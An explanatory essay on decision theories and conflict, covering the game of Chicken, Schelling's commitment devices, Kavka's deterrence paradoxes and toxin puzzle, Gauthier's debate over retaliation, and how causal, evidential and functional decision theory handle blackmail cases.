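# Decision theories that recommend conflict, and whether a decision rule can choose the opponents

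## What does it mean for a decision theory to recommend conflict?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a state, should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choice. Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. An old puzzle about fighting arises in both fields. Once an attack or a demand has come, an agent is often better off giving way than resisting. But an agent that everyone expects to give way invites attacks and demands that might never come if everyone expected it to fight. Being disposed to fight can therefore leave an agent better off overall, even if each actual fight leaves it worse off than giving way would have.

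Economists and strategists worked on this puzzle during the Cold War, when the fight they had in mind was nuclear war. More recently, some decision theorists have proposed rules under which an agent acts as it would have wanted to bind itself to act. An agent that follows such a rule may refuse a demand, or carry on a fight, even when yielding would be better for it at that moment. A decision theory can recommend conflict in this sense, which is narrower than the phrase suggests.

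### The parts of a decision

A decision rule selects one of an agent's options based on the agent's beliefs about what each option would lead to and the agent's values. Decision theorists represent those values by assigning a number, called a utility, to each outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a woman deciding whether to take her umbrella. Suppose she assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with her hands free, 8 to staying dry but carrying the umbrella, and 0 to getting wet, and thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability that the act leads to it. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it gives 8 whatever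 the weather, so she takes it.

Changing just one number can change her choice, even though she uses the same decision rule. If she thinks the chance of rain is only 10%, leaving the umbrella comes to 9, so she leaves it. If the chance is still 30% but she hates carrying things, so that being dry and encumbered is worth only 6 to her, she also leaves it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the normative theory as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside what an agent ought to want and what it is reasonable to believe. An agent that prefers war to peace and goes to war may therefore satisfy the theory. The interesting case is an agent that would much rather avoid a fight but whose decision rule leads it to fight anyway.

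### Chicken

The game of Chicken is the standard model of such a situation. Two drivers, Ann and Ben, head towards each other on a road with room for one. Each can go straight or swerve. Each wants the other to swerve, and both dread a crash. In the table, Ann's utility comes first in each cell.

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| **Ann goes straight** | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

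Ann's best choice depends on how likely she thinks Ben is to swerve. Call that probability p. Going straight is worth 5p − 100(1 − p) to her, and swerving is worth −(1 − p). Going straight is better only when p is above 99/104, or about 95%. The threshold is this high because she gains only 5 if Ben swerves but loses 100 if he doesn't.

Game theorists look for Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. Chicken has three. In the first, Ann goes straight and Ben swerves, and in the second they switch roles. In the third, both drivers choose at random and swerve with probability 99/104, which leaves each indifferent between the two moves. They then crash about once in 430 meetings, and each does slightly worse on average than if both always swerved.

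The payoffs do not settle which of the two drivers gives way. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, makes this point with a game similar to Chicken, in which two people each choose to claim something or defer. A lone claimant gets 9, two claimants lose 1 each, and anyone who defers gets nothing. As in Chicken, there is an equilibrium in which one person claims and the other defers, and another with the roles reversed. Which one they reach depends on what they already expect of each other, for instance through a shared understanding of who owns the thing. The payoffs cannot supply that understanding because they are the same for both players.

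### Why a threat needs something behind it

Ann would do well if Ben expected her to go straight. Suppose she threatens to go straight whatever he does. Ben can work out that if she sees him coming straight on, she will lose 1 by swerving and 100 by going straight, so she will swerve. An agent that chooses afresh at every moment, looking only at what each act would bring from then on, cannot make such a threat credible, because anyone who understands the agent knows that it will not follow through.

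In the classic treatment of the problem, *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling separated threats of this kind from mere reports of one's own incentives. A shopkeeper who says he will cut his prices if his rival does may only be describing what he would do anyway. But someone who threatens to bump a car that refuses to yield, or to call a costly strike over a few cents an hour, has no wish to carry out the threat, either before the event or after it. He does have a reason to *bind* himself to carry it out, because if the threat works, he won't have to.

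Schelling's example is a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He would like to pay $16,000, but the seller knows that he would go higher. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 or else forfeit $5,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, so he would walk away. A seller who knows about the bet can only take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gets his price by making it worse for himself to give in. Schelling noted that this works only if the seller sees the commitment, has not already made one of his own, and cannot pay the third party to call off the bet.

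Ann can do the same. If she arranges to forfeit more than 99 units whenever she swerves, swerving leaves her worse off than crashing, and her announcement becomes true. Or she can tear off her steering wheel and hold it up for Ben to see. In Schelling's version, the driver speeds up until she can no longer stop. Each of these moves leaves Ben with what lawyers call the last clear chance to avoid the accident. He now chooses between −1 for swerving and −100 for crashing, so he swerves.

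A threat to crash can be credible even if the crash would hurt Ann as badly as Ben. Schelling pointed out that a driver in a new car may successfully threaten to smash into an old one, and Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, likewise rejected the common argument that a credible threat has to hurt its target more than its maker. Slantchev grouped the ways of gaining credibility into three types: limiting one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk.

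The targets of threats can also bind themselves if they do it early. Schelling described police officers with numbered tickets that they could not erase. An officer who wrote down the licence number before speaking to the driver could not then withdraw the ticket, so threatening him was pointless.

A threatener can also be credible without a device. Schelling remarked that a threatener might pretend to want revenge so strongly that the desire outweighs the harm to himself, and added that this option is probably most open to people who truly are revengeful. If Ann would rather crash than be bested, her threat is believable, but it is believable because of her values, and the table above no longer describes her preferences.

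### Four decision rules

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) claims that an agent with the right decision rule needs no binding commitments, such as throwing away the steering wheel in a game of Chicken, because it already acts as it would have committed itself to act. The theory is one of several rival ways of maximising expected utility, which differ in what the agent holds fixed when it imagines doing one thing rather than another.

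To see the difference, suppose that Ben predicts what Ann will do before the cars meet, and that he is right 99% of the time. He swerves if he expects her to go straight, and otherwise goes straight.

An agent following **causal decision theory (CDT)** holds fixed everything its act does not cause. Ben has already made his prediction, so a CDT driver treats his move as settled, though unknown to her. She goes straight only if she already thinks the probability that he will swerve is above 99/104. Topper (2020) noted in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that searching for a Nash equilibrium relies on the same assumption, since each player takes the other's action as given.

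Under **evidential decision theory (EDT)**, an agent evaluates an act by what it would expect of the world on learning that it had done the act. It holds fixed only what it already knows, so its expectations about anything correlated with the act can change. Learning that Ann had gone straight would be good evidence that Ben had swerved, so going straight is worth 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 3.95 to her. Swerving is worth −0.99, so she goes straight.

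EDT can give bad advice because it acts on some irrelevant correlations. Topper imagined a world in which smoking does no harm, but a single gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. With his numbers, an EDT agent puts its chance of cancer at 65% if it smokes and 26% if it does not. It therefore gives up the pleasure of smoking, even though abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer.

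Under **functional decision theory (FDT)**, the agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure and asks which output would be best, holding fixed everything that doesn't depend on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares compared this dependence to two calculators working out the same sum on opposite sides of the globe. Their answers agree, though neither causes the other's. Ben has a working model of Ann's reasoning, so his prediction depends on the result of her reasoning. An FDT agent in Ann's place therefore goes straight at Ben, for an expected value of 3.95. A gene contains no such model, so an FDT agent smokes in Topper's imaginary world, as a CDT agent would.

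This assumes that the FDT agent has a map of which things in the world depend on its own procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares conceded that nobody yet knows how to work out such a map from observation, and called this perhaps the largest open problem in the theory. Before she can apply FDT, Ann must have a belief about whether Ben is modelling her or just happens to be cautious.

An updateless agent keeps the beliefs it had before it learned which situation it was in. It chooses a policy, meaning a plan for every situation it might meet, and sticks to it. Wei Dai invented the best-known rule of this kind, updateless decision theory, which is described in *Updateless Decision Theory* on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this work appeared. In the formal version in McAllister's *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), the agent works out the expected utility of every complete mapping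 from inputs to actions before it looks at any input, and then only has to look up its answer. FDT comes close to this, since Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent also compares policies rather than single acts.

If Ann switches from CDT to FDT, she keeps all her utilities. Yudkowsky and Soares drew this point from the philosopher James Joyce, who held that decision theories disagree about the standpoint from which an agent should evaluate its acts, not about what is valuable.

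### Three claims about fighting

People who say that a decision theory recommends fighting may mean any of three things, which are easy to confuse.

Saying that a decision theory recommends conflict may mean that, according to the theory, fighting is the best act now. Plain CDT often recommends conflict in this sense. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) surveyed formal models in which some players' values lead them to attack no matter what they expect the other side to do. Other players want peace but strike because they believe the other side may be about to strike first. Neither kind of war requires an unusual decision rule.

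They may instead mean that a *policy* of fighting is the best one to adopt in advance. Suppose Ben now moves first, and Ann sees his move before making her own. He predicts, again with 99% accuracy, whether she would swerve if she saw him coming straight at her. If her policy is to swerve in that case, he nearly always goes straight, and the policy is worth 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 5 = −0.94. If her policy is never to swerve, he nearly always swerves, and the policy is worth 3.95. Never swerving is therefore the better policy. But one time in a hundred Ben misjudges her and goes straight, and the policy then requires her to crash when she could have swerved for a loss of 1.

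A CDT driver swerves at that point, and an updateless driver does not. Whether a driver should swerve there is a long-running dispute in the philosophy of deterrence. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that if it is rational to bind oneself to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. A CDT agent would bind itself if offered the chance in time. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, observed that in a similar case such an agent would gladly commit itself and later wish it were free. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, replies that an act can be irrational even if the people disposed to do it end up richer. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests keeping the advice but treating it as cooperation with one's past self rather than as a theory of the best choice.

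The remaining claim, that one should always fight, does not follow from either of the others, because an agent that chooses the best policy will sometimes yield. If Ben predicts Ann correctly only 90% of the time, never swerving is worth −5.5 and yielding is worth −0.4, so an updateless driver yields. The break-even accuracy is just under 95%. If a crash is worth −1,000 rather than −100, never swerving is a bad policy even when Ben is 99% accurate. And if Ben has fallen asleep at the wheel, Ann's reputation for firmness doesn't help her, because he can't respond to it. Schelling made the same observation about adversaries who can't understand a threat or can't control the people they speak for.

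In each of these variations, Ann went from fighting to yielding because a probability or a utility changed, while the decision rule stayed the same. Ben could do the same calculations about Ann, since the table is symmetrical and does not mark either of them as the aggressor. Outside this example, an agent has to deal with neighbours, rivals, creditors and governments, and must decide which to resist whatever the consequences and which to accommodate. Does anything in the decision rule itself determine which of them are its opponents?

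## Can it be rational to carry out a threat that has failed to deter?

In the last version of the Chicken example, Ann did well by never swerving, but about once in a hundred meetings Ben misjudged her and her policy required her to crash. Philosophers in the 1970s and 1980s argued about the same problem in nuclear deterrence. A country may prevent a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate in kind. If the attack comes anyway, firing the missiles may kill millions abroad without saving anyone at home. Any decision rule that recommends fighting for the sake of deterrence faces this problem, whoever the opponent is.

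### An intention that is right to form and wrong to carry out

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagined a nation, N, whose only reliable protection against a rival superpower is the threat of nuclear retaliation. N is confident that the threat will work if N means it, but fears that leaks or espionage would expose a bluff. N also recognises that after a devastating surprise attack it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Retaliation would punish the leaders responsible, but it would also kill many millions of innocent civilians, and the extra fallout might destroy the human race.

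Kavka called N's position a Special Deterrent Situation. An agent in such a situation probably has to intend harm to innocent people to prevent a terrible and unjust offence, and the intention would very likely work. The threatened harm is roughly as great as that of the offence, or smaller, but the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat if the offence occurred. Kavka expected few real cases because a defender can usually bluff, though he noted that writers on nuclear strategy often claimed that only a real intention to retaliate would deter.

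Kavka argued that in this situation it is right for N to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Forming it very probably averts one catastrophe and carries only a small risk of causing another. This contradicts the seemingly obvious principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka explained that an intention usually affects the world only through the act it leads to, so people judge the intention by the act. But a deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it succeeds, the act never takes place.

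However, N may be unable to form the intention. N is not moral if it doesn't treat conclusive moral reasons as conclusive, and it is not rational if it does but is disposed to act against them. Pledging to retaliate doesn't help, because an agent that knows it will have decisive reasons to break the pledge has not formed a rational intention to keep it. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, noted that senseless revenge might also not be among the ends a rational agent can have. That would require more of rationality than efficiently pursuing whatever one happens to want.

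Kavka concluded that a good and rational agent in N's position might have a duty to corrupt itself. It could undergo re-education in the hope of coming to prefer retribution to the lives of innocent people. Strategists had already discussed handing the decision to a machine or to someone known to be vengeful, and Kavka observed that the agent's own future self could serve the same purpose.

These are puzzles about morality. Lewis's *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984) separated them from a parallel puzzle about instrumental rationality, the effective pursuit of one's ends, good or bad. Forming an intention may serve an agent's ends even when fulfilling it would not. Kavka gave the example of a small country that deters a larger one because it is disposed to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal. He traced the difficulty to the fact that an intention both completes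 the act of forming it and begins the act of carrying it out.

### The toxin puzzle

Kavka's later paper *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) gives a version of the problem with no enemy and no moral stakes. Suppose a wealthy scholar offers to put a million dollars in Ann's bank account at midnight if he believes then that she intends to drink a glass of toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make her miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at reading intentions, so pretending is unlikely to work. The payment depends only on what he believes at midnight about her intention, so nothing Ann does in the morning can affect it.

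By eight o'clock the million is either in the account or not, and drinking will only make Ann ill. Kavka thought that drinking could not then be rational. If Ann agrees and expects to be rational in the morning, then at midnight she cannot intend to drink, so she does not get the million.

The philosopher David Gauthier thought Ann should drink the toxin. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he pointed out that she would gladly pay for a device that forced her to. She could have herself strapped to a couch overnight with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight. If that convinced the scholar, the million would be worth the unpleasant night and the illness. Resolving to drink would get her the same million without the night on the couch, so Gauthier saw no reason to call the resolution irrational if using the couch was rational.

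This argument has a gap, because a person strapped to a couch makes no choice in the morning. Schwarz (2022), in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, distinguished binding oneself from choosing when discussing a related puzzle. Binding oneself, in Schwarz's sense, means turning one's future self into an automaton that executes the plan without deciding anything. An ideally rational agent might well want that ability, and might end up drinking because of it, but it doesn't follow that someone still free to choose at eight o'clock could rationally choose to drink.

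### When a policy of retaliation pays

Ten years before *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier defended retaliation itself in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). He considers a nation that wants above all to avoid a nuclear strike and, if one happens, wants as few further strikes as possible. Retaliating after an attack therefore goes against its preferences. He first sets out the conditions under which such a nation should still adopt a policy of retaliating.

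Score peace as 1 and an attack followed by retaliation as 0. An attack without retaliation gets a score of x, somewhere between the two. Let p be the probability of an attack if the nation has no deterrent policy, and q the probability if it has one. A nation with the policy gets 1 if there is no attack and 0 if there is, so its expected score is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × 0 = 1 − q.

A nation without the policy gets 1 if there is no attack and x if there is, which comes to

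(1 − p) × 1 + p × x = (1 − p) + px.

The policy is better when 1 − q is greater than (1 − p) + px. Subtracting 1 − p from both sides leaves p − q > px, and dividing by p gives

x < (p − q)/p.

The right-hand side is the share of attacks that the policy prevents. If the policy prevents none, q equals p and the share is zero, so the policy is never worth having. If it prevents them all, the share is 1, and the policy is worth having however bad retaliation would be. Otherwise, the nation has to compare the share with how much it would save by not retaliating.

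If p = 0.5, q = 0.05 and x = 0.3, the policy prevents 90% of attacks, and x is well below 0.9. The nation's expected payoff is 0.95 with the policy and 0.65 without it. If the threat were less effective and only reduced the chance of attack to 0.4, the policy would prevent 20% of attacks. The expected payoff would then be 0.6 with the policy and still 0.65 without it, so the nation should not adopt the policy.

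If a hundred nations in this position all adopt the original policy, 95 live in peace and five are attacked, retaliate and score 0. If none adopts it, 50 are attacked and score 0.3 each. The total score is 95 with the policy and 65 without it. But once the five nations have been attacked, each would do better not to retaliate, because it would then score 0.3 instead of 0. Its retaliation does nothing for the other 95, whose rivals have already been deterred.

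### From the policy to the act

Gauthier held that the five should retaliate. MacIntosh summarised the reasoning in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991): forming the intention maximises expected utility, so the intention is rational, and if an intention is rational, so is the intended act. (MacIntosh's own remedy was for the agent's preferences to change.) The inequality does not establish that a rational intention makes the act rational. It compares two policies before anyone knows whether an attack will come, and does not show how to choose once one has.

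The philosopher Anthony Kenny also linked the intention to the act, but reasoned in the opposite direction, from the act to the intention. According to Kavka, Kenny argued that because killing innocent people is wrong, a deterrent policy that involves intending to kill them is wrong too. Kavka and Lewis denied that the intention and the act must be judged the same way.

Lewis agreed with nearly all of Gauthier's paper and rejected only the claim that nobody can accept a deterrent policy and consistently reject the actions it requires. He argued that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts, so one can consistently approve of the first and condemn the second. He conceded the unhappy consequence that an act someone should perform may cause one they should not.

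Many game theorists share Lewis's view of the second act, but they conclude that the threat therefore won't deter. In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare adopts Reinhard Selten's requirement that players choose rationally at every decision point, including points they may never reach. A nation that will compare 0 with 0.3 after an attack won't retaliate, and a rival that knows this has no reason to fear it. The chance of an attack then stays at 0.5, and the nation can't achieve the 0.95. Zagare complained that classical deterrence theory avoids this result only by treating states as rational when others deter them and irrational when they do the deterring. Brams and Kilgour (1985) also thought that Gauthier's calculation made sense only if some prior commitment guaranteed that the nation would retaliate.

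One could accept all this and still advise the nation to become the kind of agent that retaliates. Derek Parfit supported such advice in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with an example he credited to Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so the robber's threats no longer influence him. It was rational for the man to take the drug even though what he does under its influence is irrational, and Parfit saw no contradiction in that.

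Gauthier thought a theory that gives this advice must be flawed, because it recommends pursuing one's aims in a way that defeats them, and then recommends becoming irrational as the way out. He thought his opponents were misled by a comparison with belief. Someone might have good reason to make themselves believe a falsehood that would make them happier, but the belief would still be false, because truth is a standard that doesn't depend on the benefits of believing. Gauthier denied that actions have an independent standard of this kind. He held that deliberation exists to serve the agent's aim, so the right way to deliberate is the one that best serves that aim, counting the opportunities it opens up as well as the acts it selects.

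Gauthier admitted that his opponents' position contained no formal inconsistency. A decision rule is also not obviously faulty just because an agent would sometimes be better off without it. If the scholar in the toxin puzzle had offered a million dollars to people who are bad at arithmetic, nobody would revise arithmetic. Gauthier's objection would be stronger if there were a rule that agents would never be better off without.

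Lewis raised a different problem for his own side. An agent cannot create an intention just by firmly saying "I shall". It has to give itself a motive, which is a kind of desire. Once the nation wants revenge, retaliating satisfies one of its desires, so perhaps retaliating is instrumentally rational after all. Lewis answered that it is rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire does not fit with the nation's other desires. This reply is plausible when the desire was recently implanted and everything else the nation cares about has been destroyed. It is less plausible for an agent that has always cared a good deal about not giving in, because its desires as a whole may favour fighting.

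### Why Gauthier changed his mind

By 1994 Gauthier had given up the claim that every threat worth making is worth carrying out. He changed his view by comparing threats with assurances, his term for sincere undertakings to do something in return for another's help.

Two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart. The first will get help with his harvest only if his neighbour believes he will help in return. He is about to sell his farm and move to Florida, so he gains nothing by helping once his own harvest is in. He is also a poor liar. If he always does whatever is best for him from that moment on, his neighbour will know it and he will harvest alone. Gauthier concluded that he should give his word and keep it, since he will still be better off than if he had never given an assurance.

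Suppose two farmers share the upkeep of a lane. The first plans to stop contributing because the second needs the lane and will maintain it anyway. The second threatens to let it fall into ruin if the first stops. If the threat works, he never has to carry it out, whereas an assurance has to be honoured when it works. If the threat fails, carrying it out leaves him with no usable lane. He would have been better off making no threat and maintaining the lane alone.

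Gauthier turned this difference into a test. An agent should stand by a commitment if doing so leaves it better off than it would have been had it made no commitment. Otherwise the commitment was foolish and the agent should do whatever is now best. By this test, Ann should drink the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. The attacked nation should not retaliate, because retaliating gives it 0 and it would have had at least 0.3 without the threat. So someone can consistently think that Ann should drink and that the nation should not retaliate.

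The test can block agreements that both sides would expect to gain from, as Gauthier illustrated with a riskier harvest. The first farmer gets 5 if neither helps the other. If they help each other, he gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, an expected 6.4, so he would like to promise his help. But in the unlucky case, keeping his promise leaves him with 0 when he could have had 5, so under the test he need not keep it. His neighbour gets 9 by harvesting alone, 10 if the help is returned and 0 if it isn't. A promise that holds only in the lucky case is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the neighbour, who turns it down. Both farmers therefore expect to do worse than if the first could commit to helping in either case.

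Under Gauthier's earlier view, the farmer would have kept his promise if it was a good bet when he made it. By the same rule, the nation would have had to retaliate. Gauthier gave up the rule because an agent who issues a threat believing it to be the best course available learns, when the threat fails, that it wasn't. Carrying out the threat anyway means ignoring that knowledge and persisting in a course that the agent can see leads to disaster.

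An updateless agent would be unmoved by this. It chose its policy knowing that there was a 5% chance of having to retaliate for nothing, and that 5% is already in the calculation that gave 0.95. The attack shows that the nation was unlucky, which is different from showing that it chose badly. I find no neutral way to settle

 this disagreement, since it turns on whether an agent should judge its act by the odds it faced beforehand or by what it now knows.

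### Policies that survive their failures

Gauthier did allow that carrying out some failed threats can be rational. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. When one threat fails, the firm can compare retaliating with never having had the policy, rather than with never having made that particular threat.

Suppose the policy earns the firm 5 each year it deters a price cut, and a price war costs 20, both measured against having no policy. If the threat works for nine years and fails in the tenth, retaliating leaves the firm 45 − 20 = 25 ahead, so it should retaliate. If the price war would cost 1,000, the policy's past and likely future earnings could not make up for it. Gauthier called this second kind of threat apocalyptic and argued that a rational agent could not sincerely make one. An all-out nuclear threat is the obvious candidate.

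This is a more moderate position, but it makes the rationality of retaliating depend on past luck. If the threat fails in the second year and the firm is about to close, retaliating leaves it with 5 − 20 = −15, so by Gauthier's test it should give in. A rival that can read the firm's accounts would know when to attack. Lewis's objection still applies, because the firm keeps the 45 it earned in the good years whether or not it retaliates.

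The revised account still has the fault that Gauthier had found in Parfit's kind of view. He acknowledged that a sincere apocalyptic threat might save an agent from serious misfortune, and that his rational agent could not make one. He concluded that no account of reasons can guarantee that an agent does best as judged from every point in time.

In many ordinary conflicts this question doesn't come up, because carrying out the threat is still worthwhile after it has failed to deter. Schelling's house buyer walks away from a price of $17,000 because he would lose his bet by paying it. A firm that will face the same competitors for decades may retaliate to protect future profits. A CDT agent would also carry out the threat in such cases, so the act can be justified without appealing to the policy behind it.

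Lewis believed that real nuclear deterrence was also of this ordinary kind. After an attack, the commander-in-chief would not know how much of the country was left, what the enemy still held in reserve, or whether a counterattack might stop the war, so he could never know that only vengeance remained. An intention to strike back only if, and only as far as, it seemed right would still be terrifying with an arsenal that large behind it. This argument depends on the size of the arsenal, because a weaker party whose useful options frighten nobody may be able to deter only with a threat that would be pointless to carry out.

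Even where a pointless threat would deter, an agent must know something about its opponents to tell whether it should become the sort of agent that carries out such threats. Schwarz showed this with Newcomb's Problem, in which a predictor offers a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The closed box contains $1 million if she predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the player would take both. People disposed to take one box tend to leave richer. Schwarz then described another predictor, who puts the million in the closed box only for people who would have taken both boxes in the original problem. With her, being disposed to take one box in the original problem is a disadvantage. A reader of Schwarz's post objected that people meet the first kind of predictor all the time and the second kind hardly ever. That may be right, but it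 is an empirical claim that doesn't follow from the decision rule.

In deterrence, the counterpart of the second predictor is a frightened rival that may strike first at exactly those nations it believes are ready to retaliate, because it expects them to be dangerous. Then q is greater than p, so the share of attacks prevented is negative, and no value of x between 0 and 1 makes the policy worth having.

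Opponents may also refuse to respond to threats. Gauthier suspected that a policy of making threats might benefit the threatener only against people who are less than fully rational, since the rational response may be a policy of resisting threats. He thought threats among fully rational agents might be altogether irrational.

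## Why does functional decision theory refuse to pay a blackmailer?

Gauthier suspected that it might be rational to adopt a policy of resisting threats. Functional decision theory (FDT) offers a way to calculate when such a policy is worth having, as Yudkowsky and Soares showed with two cases of blackmail. Once the demand has arrived, a blackmail victim's choice resembles the choice that the nation with the missiles faces after an attack, although she has made no threat of her own. She can give in and lose little, or she can refuse and be ruined, even though she would have benefited from being known as someone who would refuse.

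### The mechanical blackmailer

Suppose a blackmailer has information that would incriminate both herself and Ann. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless Ann sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, the blackmailer can't stop it. She wants the money but fears exposure, so she runs the program only if she predicts that Ann would pay. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, which they took from earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, her predictions are always right. Ann now learns by letter that the program is running and must decide whether to pay.

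Ann pays if she follows either causal decision theory (CDT) or evidential decision theory (EDT). Under CDT, she pays because her choice can't change the fact that the program is already running, so she will lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses. Under EDT, she pays because, given that the letter has come, learning that she had refused would be far worse news than learning that she had paid. The blackmailer can follow this reasoning, so she knows that CDT and EDT agents are safe to blackmail. Before the letter came, both kinds of agent would have bought a device that bound them to refuse, if anyone had offered one.

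An FDT agent uses an observation to determine which question she is answering, whereas CDT and EDT agents add it to their beliefs and hold it fixed while they compare their options. Ann's decision procedure has one output for when a letter comes and another for when none does, and she learns from the letter that she is working out the first. The blackmailer worked out the same output when she modelled Ann, so her decision to run the program also depends on it. Ann refuses because if the output is "pay", the blackmailer runs the program and Ann loses $1,000, whereas if it is "refuse", the blackmailer leaves her alone and she loses nothing.

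Even after Ann receives the letter, she evaluates refusing by imagining that it never came. This does her no harm if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, because an FDT agent then never gets the letter. It becomes a problem if the blackmailer can make mistakes, because she might then get the letter anyway.

### The termite letter

Yudkowsky and Soares call their other case XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two". In this case, CDT and FDT agree and EDT gives different advice. Ann has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether Ann would pay him $1,000 if she received a certain letter. The letter explains all this, and he sends it in only two of the four possible situations.

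| | Ann would pay | Ann would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **No termites** | letter | no letter |
| **Termites** | no letter | letter |

An EDT agent who gets the letter pays. Given the letter, paying means that her house has no termites and refusing means that it does, so paying is much better news. But paying does not get rid of termites, and as Soares and Levinstein observed in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, people's willingness to pay such letters has no effect on how often their houses are infested. Anyone who can predict an EDT agent well can keep taking her money by sending her good news of this kind.

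A CDT agent refuses because paying can't change whether she has termites. An FDT agent refuses because the output of her decision procedure affects whether she gets a letter, but not whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is 10%, a policy of refusing has an expected cost of 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000. A policy of paying adds 0.9 × $1,000 = $900, for a total of $100,900.

A CDT agent and an FDT agent who both have termites and refuse to pay would explain their refusals differently. The CDT agent thinks that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and had termites, which would make the infallible predictor wrong. The FDT agent thinks that if she were the sort to pay, no letter would have come.

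The predictor's accuracy doesn't affect what FDT recommends here, because paying never gets rid of termites. Paying the mechanical blackmailer does prevent the harm, so the case for refusing her depends entirely on her ability to tell refusers from payers.

### How accurate does the blackmailer have to be?

Let e be the chance that the blackmailer targets Ann if Ann's policy is to refuse, and let g be the chance if her policy is to pay. Refusing then has an expected cost of $1,000,000 × e, and paying has an expected cost of $1,000 × g. Refusing is better when

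1,000,000e < 1,000g, which means e < g/1,000.

Payers must receive demands more than a thousand times as often as refusers. If the blackmailer always targets payers, g is 1, so e must be below 0.1%.

| Blackmailer | e | g | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of paying | FDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 0 | 100% | $0 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| Targets 9 refusers in 10,000 | 0.09% | 100% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuse |
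| Targets 11 refusers in 10,000 | 0.11% | 100% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pay |
| Is right about anyone 99% of the time | 1% | 99% | $10,000 | $990 | Pay |
| Targets everyone | 100% | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Pay |

Yudkowsky and Soares used an error rate of 0.09% in their example and said that the agent would pay if the rate were 0.011%. They must have meant 0.11%, because at 0.011% refusing would cost the agent only $110 on average.

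FDT therefore sometimes tells Ann to pay. An accuracy of 99% was enough to make never swerving a good policy in Chicken, but it is far too low to make refusing a good policy here, because the damage is a thousand times the demand. Ann should refuse only if e is below g multiplied by the demand and divided by the damage, so a smaller demand requires a lower e. If the blackmailer always targets payers and asks for $500,000, Ann should refuse even if nearly half of all refusers get a letter anyway. If the demand is $1, she should refuse only if fewer than one refuser in a million gets one.

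### Blackmailers who would act anyway

Ann might find a boulder above her house with a demand for $1,000 painted on it. It will roll down the hill tomorrow unless she puts the money into its coin-operated catch. Whoever set it up died long ago and had never heard of her. She faces the same danger whether she is a payer or a refuser, so e and g are equal, and no refusal can satisfy the inequality. An FDT agent pays, just as she would pay to fix a leaking roof.

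Some blackmailers, like the boulder, don't respond to Ann's willingness to refuse. They may pick names from the telephone directory, or enjoy ruining people so much that they don't care who pays. Ann's firmness also can't influence a blackmailer who has settled on a policy of never backing down, whatever her victims do. The mechanical case avoids this problem because its blackmailer adapts to Ann by stipulation.

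The telephone-directory blackmailer is more responsive to his victims' decisions than he seems if his letters have to turn a profit. One refusal won't put him out of business, but refusals from the whole town will. Yudkowsky and Soares described ten voters who each gain $1,000,000 only if all ten pay $1,000 to vote. An FDT agent who knows that the other nine reason as she does will vote, because her procedure's output decides all ten votes. Similarly, if most of the town reasons as Ann does, her procedure's output affects whether the blackmailer finds it worth writing to anyone.

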